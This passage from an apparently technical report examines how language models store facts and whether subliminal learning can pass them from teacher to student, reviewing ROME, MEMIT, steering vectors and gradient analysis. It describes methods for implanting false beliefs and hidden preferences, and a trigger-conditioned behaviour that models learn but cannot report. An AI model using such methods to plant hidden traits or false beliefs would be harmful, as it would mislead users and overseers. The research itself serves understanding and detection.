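Next, information about the relation moves to the last position in the prompt, where attention in the upper layers uses it to select the right piece of information about the subject. When Geva and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt in somewhat earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent. In GPT-2, at least one attention layer promoted the model's final answer more than any other token for 68 per cent of the facts, compared with 31 per cent for MLP layers.

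Attention heads can store facts as well as move those supplied by MLP layers. In 30 per cent of these extractions in GPT-2, and 39 per cent in GPT-J, the weights of some attention head linked the subject to the answer. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compared several model families and confirmed that early MLP layers are important in GPT-style models, but found that the associations were more concentrated in attention in Qwen-based models. Many experiments on subliminal learning use Qwen models, so the second premise may name the wrong layers for them. The geometric explanation can still hold, because it requires facts to be spread out and input-dependent but doesn't require them to be in MLP layers.

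### Writing one fact into a weight matrix

Causal tracing locates activations that matter for recall, but it doesn't show how the weights store a fact. Meng and colleagues therefore tried to write new facts into the model. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes only the second matrix of a single MLP layer. It could be used, for example, to change the Eiffel Tower's stored location to Rome.

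ROME treats the second matrix, $W$, as a memory in its own right. Its input is the full list of neuron activations, which now serves as a single key $k$, and its output $Wk$ is what the layer adds to the residual stream. A key in this sense is a pattern across thousands of neurons. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys already in use and the columns of $V$ their values. ROME looks for a new matrix $\hat W$ that keeps $\hat W K$ as close as possible to $V$ and also satisfies $\hat W k_* = v_*$, where $k_*$ stands for the Eiffel Tower and $v_*$ for its new location. The solution is

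$$\hat W = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}.$$

Meng and colleagues found $k_*$ by running the model on the subject's name after each of 50 short random texts and averaging the neuron activations at the name's last token. They found $v_*$ by searching for an output vector that makes the model continue the prompt with "Rome". The search also penalised changes to what the model predicts after "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model would still describe it as a tower.

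The matrix $C = KK^T$, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which activation patterns are common. Multiplying $k_*$ by the inverse of $C$ plays down the parts that many other subjects share and emphasises what is distinctive about the Eiffel Tower. The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the difference between the output the experimenter wants and the layer's current output. The denominator is a single number that sets how strong the change is.

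For any key $k$, the edited matrix gives

$$\hat W k = Wk + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T k.$$

The factor after $\Lambda$ is a number that measures how well $k$ matches the Eiffel Tower's key, $k_*$. If $k = k_*$, this factor cancels the denominator of $\Lambda$, and the output is exactly $v_*$. In a two-dimensional example, let $C$ be the identity matrix, $k_* = (1, 0)$, the current output $(0, 1)$ and the desired output $(1, 0)$. Then $\Lambda = (1, -1)$. The output for a subject with key $(0, 1)$ does not change, and the output for one with key $(0.2, 1)$ changes by a fifth of $\Lambda$.

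The edit can change every entry of $W$, but it has rank one because it is the product of a column vector and a row vector. For any input, it can change the layer's output only along $\Lambda$. The rank-8 LoRA used in the first subliminal learning study has more than enough rank to represent such an edit.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements, by making 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL. After an edit, the false answer was more probable than the true one in essentially every case, and in 96.4 per cent of cases when they reworded the prompt. They also tested prompts about related subjects, which the edits should not have affected. The correct answer was more probable than the false one for 75.4 per cent of these prompts, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also inserted the false facts, but the correct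 answer was then more probable for only 40.4 per cent of the related prompts.

The edits affected more than the exact wording. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model credited him with inventing the first vaccine, but it still gave Robert Millikan's field as physics. Dai and colleagues' neuron method did much worse in the same comparison, making the false answer more probable than the true one in only 28.7 per cent of cases, against 22.2 per cent with no edit. A fact in GPT-2 XL thus seems to depend on a pattern across many neurons, even though a rank-one change is enough to write it.

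ROME's edits are narrower than what a person would call knowing a fact. Adding the fact that the Space Needle is the landmark of Seattle doesn't add the reverse, that the landmark of Seattle is the Space Needle, which needs a second edit. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) similarly objects that edits made with ROME or knowledge neurons often fail to carry over to symmetric or synonymous statements, so they may change patterns of tokens more than knowledge. But the facts in the debate about subliminal learning are equally narrow.

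### Thousands of facts at once

ROME edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma et al., 2022) introduced its successor, MEMIT, which inserts thousands together. For each fact, MEMIT first finds a vector that makes the model give the new answer when added to the residual stream at the subject's last token. This resembles a steering vector, except that it belongs to one subject. MEMIT then changes the weights of several MLP layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J) so that together they produce each vector whenever its subject comes up.

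The change to each layer's matrix is

$$\Delta = R K_1^T (C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}.$$

Each column of $K_1$ is the key of a new fact, and the matching column of $R$ is the output still missing for that fact. $C_0$ protects old memories, as $C$ does in ROME. With only one new fact, $\Delta$ has rank one and equals ROME's change multiplied by $a/(1+a)$, where $a = k_*^T C_0^{-1} k_*$, which makes it slightly weaker. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) gives the general reason for the difference. Both methods are designed to preserve old associations while storing new ones, but ROME requires the new one to be stored exactly, whereas MEMIT allows a small error.

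Each additional fact adds a column to $R$ and $K_1$ and can raise the rank of $\Delta$ by one, up to the limit set by the size of the matrix. This is the clearest sense in which factual knowledge is high-dimensional. A thousand unrelated facts generally need a thousand different keys and many different outputs, although a single fact needs only one key and one output.

GPT-J can hold 10,000 false facts inserted with MEMIT. After the edits, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one for 98.9 per cent of the original prompts and 88.6 per cent of reworded ones. For prompts about related subjects, the correct answer remained more probable in 73.7 per cent of cases, down from 83.5 per cent before the edits. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row instead left all three figures close to 50 per cent.

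The facts also interfere with one another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT to insert facts one by one from a set of 2,000 and found that answers about related subjects got steadily worse. This would not happen if the facts occupied separate weights.

### The dispute over location

ROME successfully edited facts at a layer that causal tracing had picked out, which seemed to confirm that facts are stored there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. The study measured each fact's tracing effect at each layer and used ROME to edit the fact at nine layers. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, editing should work best where the tracing effect is largest.

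The tracing effect barely helped predict whether an edit would succeed. The layer edited explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13). Many facts appeared to be stored in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet ROME could change them by editing layer 6.

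Editing success varied little in this test, which left little for tracing to explain. ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so the high figure for layer choice presumably reflects the failures at that layer. But they repeated the analysis with other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where success varied more. Tracing still never explained more than 3.2 per cent of the variation beyond what layer choice explained. It explained the most when the editing task used the same noisy prompts as causal tracing.

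Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

This makes ROME weaker evidence about how models store facts from pretraining. The original association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris might involve a dozen layers and several attention heads, and ROME's edit might override them. The result still matters for subliminal learning, where the teacher usually has a fact that the student lacks. ROME shows that two such models can differ by a single rank-one change, though ordinary training on the fact might well produce a more complicated difference.

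### How many bits facts take up

Another way to study storage is to ask how much a model can hold in total. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented biographies. Each person has a randomly chosen gender, birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer. With 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers, one biography contains

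$$\log_2(2 \cdot 67{,}200 \cdot 200 \cdot 300 \cdot 100 \cdot 263) \approx 47.6 \text{ bits},$$

not counting the name. A million people, with their names, come to about 55 million bits. For models that recalled the biographies imperfectly, Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the total according to the size of their errors.

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. This held for models of 1 million to 500 million parameters, whatever their depth or width. At 2 bits per parameter, storing a million biographies would take a model of roughly 27 million parameters. When each fact appeared only 100 times, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Models without any MLP layers stored as much as the others after 1,000 appearances, so attention can evidently store facts too, given enough training. After 100 appearances, they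 stored clearly less than the others.

The total has to grow with the number of facts because the facts are independent. Suppose a model must know the birth cities of $N$ people, each drawn at random from $T$ cities. There are $T^N$ possible lists, and each needs a different setting of the weights. If the weights contain $B$ bits, they have at most $2^B$ settings, so

$$B \geq N \log_2 T.$$

For 200 cities, this comes to 7.6 bits per person. If everyone had been born in Paris, one rule would cover the whole list, and the number of bits needed would not grow with $N$. A disposition is similar, because one preference for owls covers any number of prompts.

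This argument applies to large collections of facts. Specifying one birth city out of 200 takes 7.6 bits, the same as specifying a favourite animal out of 200. A single fact should therefore be no harder to pass to a student model than a liking for owls, if only information content matters.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated capacity using random sequences of tokens rather than facts. They wanted to separate memorisation from generalisation, since a model that gives the right value for $2^{100}$ may have calculated it. They measured memorisation by how much further a text can be compressed with access to the trained model than a reference model allows. They trained small GPT-style models, with up to about 7 million parameters, on the random sequences, where there is nothing to generalise. As the dataset grew, the amount memorised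 rose and then levelled off at an average of 3.5 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.8 with 32-bit numbers.

These figures are higher than Allen-Zhu and Li's, perhaps because random sequences have no sentence structure to learn and the models only had to reproduce them, not answer questions. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two studies into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and uses models' factual knowledge to estimate their size when developers don't disclose it. It also cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, after 100 passes through the data.

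### What "distributed" can mean

Calling a fact distributed can mean that it involves many weights or that it needs many independent directions in weight space. *Memorization for Good* (2023) shows how much the two can differ. In that experiment, GPT-2 had only 1,000 adjustable numbers, each of which moved the model's weights along a fixed random direction. The model still learned to reproduce random orderings of bytes perfectly. The memorised information could involve any number of weights, but it occupied at most 1,000 dimensions of a space with more than 100 million.

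Large bodies of memorised material seem to spread out in both senses. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) studies curvature, which is how sharply a model's prediction error rises when its weights move in a given direction. The error on a memorised item rises steeply along certain directions, which differ from item to item. General skills rely on directions that matter moderately for almost every example. If each of 100 memorised items has a curvature of 100 along its own direction and zero along the others, the average curvature along each of those directions is only 1, while a shared direction with a curvature of 10 for every item averages 10. The directions for memorised material therefore look flatter than those for general skills when averaged over many examples. Arithmetic and logical reasoning lie between the extremes, since a model may have memorised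 some of the rules it applies.

The evidence thus supports the second premise well for a large body of facts but poorly for a single fact. If a single fact fails to transfer through number lists, a plausible reason is that its key is nearly inactive while the teacher writes numbers. The number of dimensions the fact needs is an unlikely reason.

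## Learned knowledge that behaves like a single direction

A stored fact that takes effect only when its subject comes up should have little influence while a model writes numbers. Some facts seem to have a wider effect, because fine-tuning a model on a single fact can shift its activations in much the same direction on every text, including unrelated text. Such a fact would resemble a disposition, so under the geometric explanation at least part of it should be able to transfer.

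### Inferring a fact from scattered evidence

Suppose a model trains on thousands of statements like "the distance between City 50337 and Sydney is 16,900 km". No single statement identifies the city, but together they fit only Paris. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) found that models fine-tuned on such data can often name the city. They call this out-of-context reasoning because the evidence appears only in the training data, not in the prompt.

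Their location experiment used GPT-3.5 and five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos), with each name replaced by a random code. The 25,225 training examples gave noisy distances and compass directions from these cities to others at least 2,000 km away, so that a nearby city couldn't reveal the answer. When asked which city a code stood for, the models gave the right name 56 per cent of the time. The training data never mentioned food, but in multiple-choice questions the models assigned the right local dish an average probability of 57 per cent, even though the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

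The models also learned to write definitions for many of 19 simple arithmetic functions, such as $x + 14$, from pairs of inputs and outputs. In another task, they saw individual flips of a biased coin. Telling a 70 per cent chance of heads from an 80 per cent chance with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models had to combine many examples. Treutlein and colleagues looked at the probabilities that 24 fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models gave to the two answers, and could tell which coin the model had trained on in 22 cases. The models did poorly, though better than chance, when they had to identify both of two unnamed functions that had generated the data.

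GPT-3.5 did worse when it saw up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of training on them. Treutlein and colleagues infer that the models probably learn the hidden fact during fine-tuning, rather than working it out from memorised examples when asked a question.

### One vector in place of fine-tuning

In that case, fine-tuning must leave something in the model that links the code to Paris. Wang, Engels and colleagues looked for it in Gemma 3 12B in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), and concluded that the change often amounts to adding one steering vector. They used the location and function tasks and two tasks about risk. In the simpler risk task, the model learns, without any labels, always to choose the riskier of two options (or always the safer one), and then has to describe its attitude to risk. In the trigger task, it learns to choose risky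 options only when a trigger appears in the prompt, and then has to report that it has such a trigger.

The researchers applied LoRA with a rank of 64 to the MLP layers, either throughout the model or only to the last matrix of one layer. One layer was often enough, with layer 22 working best for risk, layer 2 for the function $3x + 2$ and layer 15 for Tokyo. Models with LoRA in every layer almost completely failed the function and location tests, probably because they overfitted the training examples.

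A rank-64 LoRA can add vectors that point in many different directions to a layer's output. Wang and colleagues computed the added vector for the last 20 tokens each of a training example and a passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet in 1805. In all the tasks without a trigger, nearly every pair of these 40 vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1.

The vectors therefore lie along one line, but this doesn't show that the change is constant, because cosine similarity ignores length and the researchers also ignored the sign. A ROME edit would pass the same test perfectly, although it acts mainly on the edited subject.

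Replacing the LoRA with a fixed vector is a better test. Wang and colleagues first averaged the vectors that LoRA added, after scaling each to length one. For the function $3x + 2$, steering with this average came close to the LoRA's results in early layers, but varied more between runs and generalised less well. They also trained steering vectors directly, leaving the model's weights unchanged. These vectors did at least as well as LoRA in all the tasks without a trigger.

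However, in the function and location tasks they added the trained vector only at the tokens of the code name, so the change depended on the input. MEMIT similarly supplies a vector at a subject's last token. They applied the vector regardless of the prompt's topic only in the risk tasks, where they added it at the last token before the answer, and a taste for risk is a disposition rather than a fact. The results also concern one function or one city at a time, whereas Treutlein and colleagues trained each model on 19 functions or five cities.

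The facts in these experiments don't have a unique direction either. An obvious candidate for a function's vector is the model's average activation for the real function's name minus its activation for the code name. This difference works as a steering vector in early layers, but the trained vectors had little similarity to it. The trained vectors also differed considerably from one another when training started from different random values.

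In the trigger task, neither LoRA nor a trained vector enabled the model to report its trigger, but both taught it the behaviour almost perfectly. This is surprising for the vector, because Wang and colleagues added it at the last token whether or not the trigger was present. They suggest that the vector makes the behaviour depend on the prompt by changing what the last token attends to. If the trigger's tokens happen to contain information that favours risk, the altered attention picks it up only when those tokens are present. The trigger stopped working when the researchers restored the original model's attention queries, the vectors that determine what a token attends to.

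A single vector can also improve a capability. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), one trained vector in one layer recovered a substantial part of full fine-tuning's gain on six reasoning benchmarks. The vector seems more likely to make the model use problem-solving methods it already has than to contain such methods itself.

### Why many facts need more than one vector

Suppose that one code stands for Paris and another for Tokyo, and an experimenter adds the same vector $v$ at both. If the model processes the two codes similarly, $v$ changes the logits similarly after both, so a vector that favours Paris after one code will also favour it after the other. The trigger task shows that one vector can sometimes have different effects on different prompts, so a single vector might encode a few facts by using differences that already exist in the model. To encode hundreds of arbitrary pairings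 of codes and cities, it would need a suitable difference to exist by chance for each one.

Real facts pose the same problem. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied relations such as "plays the instrument", which links Miles Davis to the trumpet and Carol Jantsch to the tuba. Let $s$ be the activation vector at the subject's last token in some intermediate layer, and $o$ the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the answer. The layers in between compute $o$ from $s$ in a complicated, nonlinear way. For each relation $r$, the researchers replaced this computation with

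$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W_r s + b_r.$$

The matrix $W_r$ describes how $o$ changes when $s$ changes slightly, averaged over eight example subjects. The vector $b_r$ is the same for every subject, and $\beta$ is a number above 1 that corrects for $W_r$ tending to underestimate the change.

They tested 47 relations in GPT-J, using only facts that the model recalled correctly. For almost half of the relations, the formula predicted the same first token as the model for more than 60 per cent of subjects. It failed for others, such as the link between a company and its CEO, so the model must compute those in some less linear way.

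Hernandez and colleagues also tried the simpler formula $s + b$, which only adds a constant vector, and it did much worse. Adding the same $b$ to the vectors for Davis and Jantsch leaves the difference between them unchanged, so it gives the right answers only if their vectors already differ in the way that "trumpet" and "tuba" do. A linear relation therefore needs a whole matrix, rather than a single direction, to read out facts that earlier layers have put into the subject's vector. A single vector is still enough to change one fact about one subject. By inverting $W_r$, the researchers calculated how to shift the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would name the guitar instead.

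### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

Even when a fact itself needs an input-dependent change, training on it may have a constant side effect. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such effects in 33 fine-tuned models. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 pieces of unrelated text and calculated the average difference between their activations,

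$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}\left(h^{\mathrm{ft}}_{i,j} - h^{\mathrm{base}}_{i,j}\right),$$

where $h^{\mathrm{ft}}_{i,j}$ and $h^{\mathrm{base}}_{i,j}$ are the middle-layer activations of the fine-tuned and original models at token $j$ of text $i$. They did this for each of the first five tokens. Averaging removes most of what depends on a particular text, so $\bar\delta_j$ approximates the constant part of the change.

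To interpret this vector, the researchers steered the fine-tuned model with it. They also inserted it into a prompt that makes the model repeat tokens, which reveals the words the vector most resembles. GPT-5 then used the results to guess the purpose of the fine-tuning, and another model graded each guess from 1 to 5.

One of the 33 models, a Qwen2.5-7B student from the first subliminal learning study, had acquired a preference for cats by training only on number lists. The words closest to its vector included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model with the vector and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about cat coffee. GPT-5 identified the preference without questioning the model. This is good evidence for the first premise, at least for this student, because the preference showed up as a nearly constant shift on unrelated text.

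Another 20 models had trained on synthetic documents that presented false claims as true. One set gives seven bad tips for baking cakes, such as heating the oven to 450°F and using butter straight from the freezer. In Gemma 3 1B, the resulting vector yielded words such as "culinary" and "masterful", and steering with it produced what looked like the start of a scientific text about cakes. GPT-5 guessed that the training data contained technical culinary instruction. The guess received a grade of 3. Stating one tip exactly would have been enough for a 4, so the guess evidently stated none exactly.

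This result seems fairly typical. For models trained on false facts, a grade of 2 requires only the rough topic. A 3 requires the exact topic and a vague version of at least one claim, and a 4 requires vague versions of about a quarter of the claims or exact versions of a tenth. When GPT-5 could not question the models, it scored at least 2 on 82 per cent of the 33 models but at least 4 on only eight of them (24 per cent). It therefore scored below 4 on at least 12 of the 20 models trained on false facts. The traces usually reveal the subject matter, but much less often the specific content.

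Minder and colleagues think the constant shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents better by shifting its activations towards cakes on every text. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part of the original model's activations:

$$\tilde h = P h^{\mathrm{base}} + (I - P)h^{\mathrm{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^T}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}.$$

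All three models tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. On unrelated text, two improved and the third became slightly worse.

Mixing ordinary web text into the training data weakened the trace. One web text for every ten synthetic documents was enough for a clear effect, and with equal numbers GPT-5's average grade fell to 2 or below. The models also became less likely to accept the false facts. This loss was large in Llama 3.2 1B but much smaller in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, which suggests that most of what the latter two learned didn't depend on the constant shift. Full fine-tuning left a slightly stronger trace than LoRA did. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no trace.

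The shift also affects what a model is likely to write. *Diff Mining* compares the logits of a fine-tuned model with those of its original and finds that the differences also reveal the training objective on unrelated text. A teacher trained on the cake documents might therefore pass on an interest in cakes through its output, but not the wrong temperature.

### How firmly models hold implanted facts

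A model that repeats a false claim without using it for anything else has learned little more than a phrase. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measures what it calls belief depth. A model believes a claim deeply if it uses the claim in related tasks, maintains it under challenge and represents it internally much as it represents genuine knowledge. The paper tested 24 false facts, mostly one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. They ranged from plausible ones, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025, to absurd ones, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

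One study compared three ways of implanting a fact: a persuasive system prompt, AlphaEdit, a recent method that edits weights directly, and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts. AlphaEdit did poorly, but prompting and fine-tuning led models to use the false facts in indirectly related tasks. For example, models used the claim that cakes bake at 450°F when writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

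Only the fine-tuned models kept asserting most of the false facts when challenged. Prompted models often abandoned a false claim when a second model argued against it over four turns, or when the experimenters told them to reason from first principles. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to strengthen prompting by training a model on documents paired with system prompts that state the relevant facts. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the trained model still abandoned the claims in longer arguments.

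Even fine-tuning was less reliable for absurd facts. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but labelled it as false when asked to find errors in a text.

Slocum and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to separate true statements from false ones using the model's activations. For most of the facts they had implanted by prompting or fine-tuning, the classifiers labelled the false version true and the real one false. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and trained classifiers specifically to recognise the false ones. These classifiers caught most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events.

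These classifiers look for a direction that true statements share. Such a direction contains no information about ovens or Indonesia, so a model that holds 40 facts must distinguish them in some other way.

Fine-tuning a model on a fact can also give it a tendency to mention that fact. Slocum and colleagues added the web texts and put a tag at the start of each synthetic document because models otherwise mentioned the implanted fact too readily in answers to unrelated questions. A model trained without these precautions learns both a fact about cakes and a tendency to talk about it, much as a model that loves owls puts them in its stories. With the precautions, a model can hold the same false belief about oven temperatures without bringing it up in unrelated answers.

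## Why a constant change should transfer more easily than a stored fact

The third premise of the geometric explanation is that unrelated data can carry a change confined to a few directions but not one spread across many. The mathematics of a single training step supports only a weaker claim, that transfer depends on how much the teacher's change alters its outputs on the transfer data and hardly at all on the number of directions.

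### Four properties behind one contrast

Calling dispositions low-dimensional and facts distributed mixes up four properties of a change to a model: the number of directions the activations move in, the rank of the weight change, the number of layers involved, and whether the change affects every prompt or only some.

| Change to the model | Activation directions | Rank of weight change | Layers | Prompts affected |
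|---|---|---|---|---|
| One steering vector in one layer | 1 | at most 1 | 1 | all |
| The same vector in 24 layers | 1 | at most 1 per layer | 24 | all |
| One fact written by ROME | 1 | 1 | 1 | mainly those about its subject |
| 10,000 facts written by MEMIT | thousands | thousands | 6 | mainly those about the edited subjects |

As weight changes, a steering vector and a ROME edit differ only in the input pattern they respond to. A layer can add the vector $v$ to all its outputs through the change $v m^T$, where $m$ is a pattern that every input contains. The change for a single fact is $v k_*^T$, where $k_*$ is the key of one subject.

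A trait can also be both low-dimensional and widely distributed. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a preference for cats and trained students to match its hidden state at only a few randomly chosen positions out of 3,584. Students that matched two to five positions named the cat in 50 to 63 per cent of answers, compared with about 6 per cent for students that matched one and about 3 per cent for an unbiased model. Almost any small set of activations therefore contains much of the preference. Because hidden states are a much richer signal than number lists, this is stronger evidence about the trait than about how easily it transfers.

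Transfer needs more data when the student's weight change has a high rank, at least with number lists. Nief and colleagues had found that transfer peaked at intermediate LoRA ranks, and neither they nor Blank and colleagues saw any with full fine-tuning. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, adjusted the learning rate and added data, and obtained transfer at every rank from 2 to 256 and with full fine-tuning. Low ranks needed only 10,000 examples, while full fine-tuning approached their results only as its data grew towards a million. Repeating 10,000 examples 40 times worked less well than going through 25,800 different ones twice.

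Even the distinction between constant and input-dependent changes is a matter of degree. When Nief and colleagues trained students with Qwen's default system prompt and then replaced or removed it before testing, the students' preference for the target animal weakened or disappeared. The students evidently had not learned a vector that acts equally on every prompt.

### What one training step passes on

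Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta_0$, and that the teacher's weights then change by $\Delta$. Let $f(\theta)$ be the list of all the outputs that a model with weights $\theta$ computes on the transfer data. The matrix $J$ records how much each of these outputs responds to a small change in each weight. If $\Delta$ is small, the teacher's outputs are approximately $f(\theta_0) + J\Delta$, and a student that tries to match them under a squared loss minimises

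$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f(\theta) - f(\theta_0) - J\Delta \rVert^2.$$

At the starting weights the gradient of this loss is $-J^TJ\Delta$. One small step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes the student's weights by

$$\delta = \eta J^T J \Delta.$$

To compare this step with the teacher's change, take their inner product:

$$\Delta^T\delta = \eta\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

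The step never points away from the teacher's change, $\Delta$. If that change has no effect on the transfer data, $J\Delta$ is zero and the student doesn't move. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, attributes this result to the first study, which proved that a gradient step on any teacher output moves the student towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction.

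The student's step usually distorts the teacher's change. In a model with two weights, suppose $J^TJ$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.01, so the transfer data depend strongly on the first weight and barely on the second. A teacher change of $(1, 1)$ then gives a student step of $\eta(4, 0.01)$, which is almost entirely in the first weight.

Language models are trained with a cross-entropy loss rather than a squared loss, so $J^TJ$ is replaced by the average of $J^T(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^T)J$ over token positions, where $p$ contains the original model's next-token probabilities. This matrix gives little weight to improbable tokens. While the teacher writes numbers, "owl" and "Paris" are both very improbable, so the student learns mostly from small shifts in the probabilities of digits and separators. This hinders the transfer of an owl preference as much as that of a false birthplace.

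The formula is the same whether $\Delta$ contains a preference, a fact or a capability. In the MNIST version of the experiment, the ability to recognise digits transfers. The network has ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs that the teacher's training ignores. The student is trained only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. In a replication by Li, Ying and colleagues, it then classified 75 per cent of real digits correctly, compared with 8 per cent without this training and 10 per cent with different starting weights. Freezing the layers that both sets of outputs share also reduced accuracy to 8 per cent.

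The student's answer to a test prompt $x$ changes, to first order, by

$$J_x\delta = \eta J_x J^T J\Delta,$$

where $J_x$ describes how the outputs on $x$ depend on the weights. Two things must therefore happen for a false birthplace to transfer. Storing it must alter the teacher's number lists, and the student's training on those lists must adjust weights that affect questions about Curie. Li, Ying and colleagues analyse the product $J_xJ^T$ and conclude that varied inputs should work best because they involve more of the network. They varied the teacher's prompts and found a preference for cats in 91 per cent of answers after training on numbers, 63 per cent after gibberish and 34 per cent after replies to medical questions. The low figure for medical text fits their theory, but it is not obvious why number lists should involve more of the network than gibberish does.

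### A fact and a constant shift in one linear layer

A calculation for a single linear layer shows how much more easily a constant shift could transfer than a stored fact. The calculation is original to this report and heavily idealised.

The teacher's layer differs from the student's by one fact, $v k_*^T$. The transfer data give the layer $N$ inputs $k_1, \dots, k_N$, all of length one, as is $k_*$. The student sees the exact output of the teacher's layer for each input and takes one small step under a squared loss, which changes its matrix by

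$$\delta W = \eta\, v\, k_*^T \sum_{i=1}^N k_i k_i^T.$$

To find out how much of the fact the student has learned, apply this change to the fact's own key:

$$\delta W\, k_* = \eta\, v \sum_{i=1}^N (k_*^T k_i)^2.$$

Each MLP layer in GPT-J has 16,384 neurons. For random inputs of that dimension, the average value of $(k_*^Tk_i)^2$ is 1/16,384, so the student's recall grows as $N/16{,}384$. If the teacher instead added $v$ to every output and the student had an adjustable constant term, each input would contribute the full $\eta v$ and the total would grow as $N$. Although both changes use one direction, $v$, in one layer, the student needs 16,384 random inputs to learn as much of the fact as it learns of the constant shift from one. It learns nothing about the fact from inputs orthogonal to $k_*$.

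Real inputs overlap more than random vectors do. If every input has an inner product of 0.1 with $k_*$, recall grows as $N/100$, about 164 times faster than with random vectors. But another subject whose key overlaps equally with the inputs receives the same push along $v$. If $v$ makes the model say "Paris" after Curie's name, the student becomes more likely to say it after the other person's name too. This overlap transfers a general tendency to say "Paris", which is a disposition, but not the link to Curie.

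The calculation also creates a problem for the third premise. A student trained until it matches the teacher exactly on $N$ random inputs recalls the fact at about $N/16{,}384$ of its full strength, and perfectly once $N$ reaches 16,384. Ten thousand number lists contain many more token positions than that, so the fact would transfer completely if the inputs were varied enough and the outputs were exact. A failure to transfer would therefore need a cause other than too few inputs, such as number lists producing activations that are too similar to one another, or sampled tokens being too noisy a record of the teacher's outputs.

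### Many steps and sampled tokens

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, point out that the theorem covers only the first step. Later steps start from different weights, where $J$ may have changed. If $J$ stays roughly constant, a student trained to fit the transfer data perfectly recovers all of the part of $\Delta$ that affects its outputs on those data, but none of the rest. This approximation fails if the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point, and in their experiments, increasing the size of the change eventually made it transfer less well.

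Zhang and Chen also tested a change that might not affect the teacher's outputs on the transfer data. They trained image classifiers on both handwritten digits and clothing, then taught a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals while still classifying digits correctly. The student started from the unmodified classifier and learned only to match the teacher's digit outputs on images of digits. Two small convolutional networks passed on essentially none of the confusion. In a simpler network with four hidden units, the student's confusion rate averaged 41 per cent of the teacher's, and wider networks of this type transmitted less. Simulated quantum networks passed on the most, about 95 per cent, which Zhang and Chen attribute to the way quantum circuits spread any change across all outputs.

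In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite case, a teacher that differs from the student by one constant vector. They trained this vector on 50 questions and answers to make Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma 2 9B name a particular animal, and added it at every token in most of the layers. The student could adjust only a vector of the same kind, so the researchers could compare the two directly.

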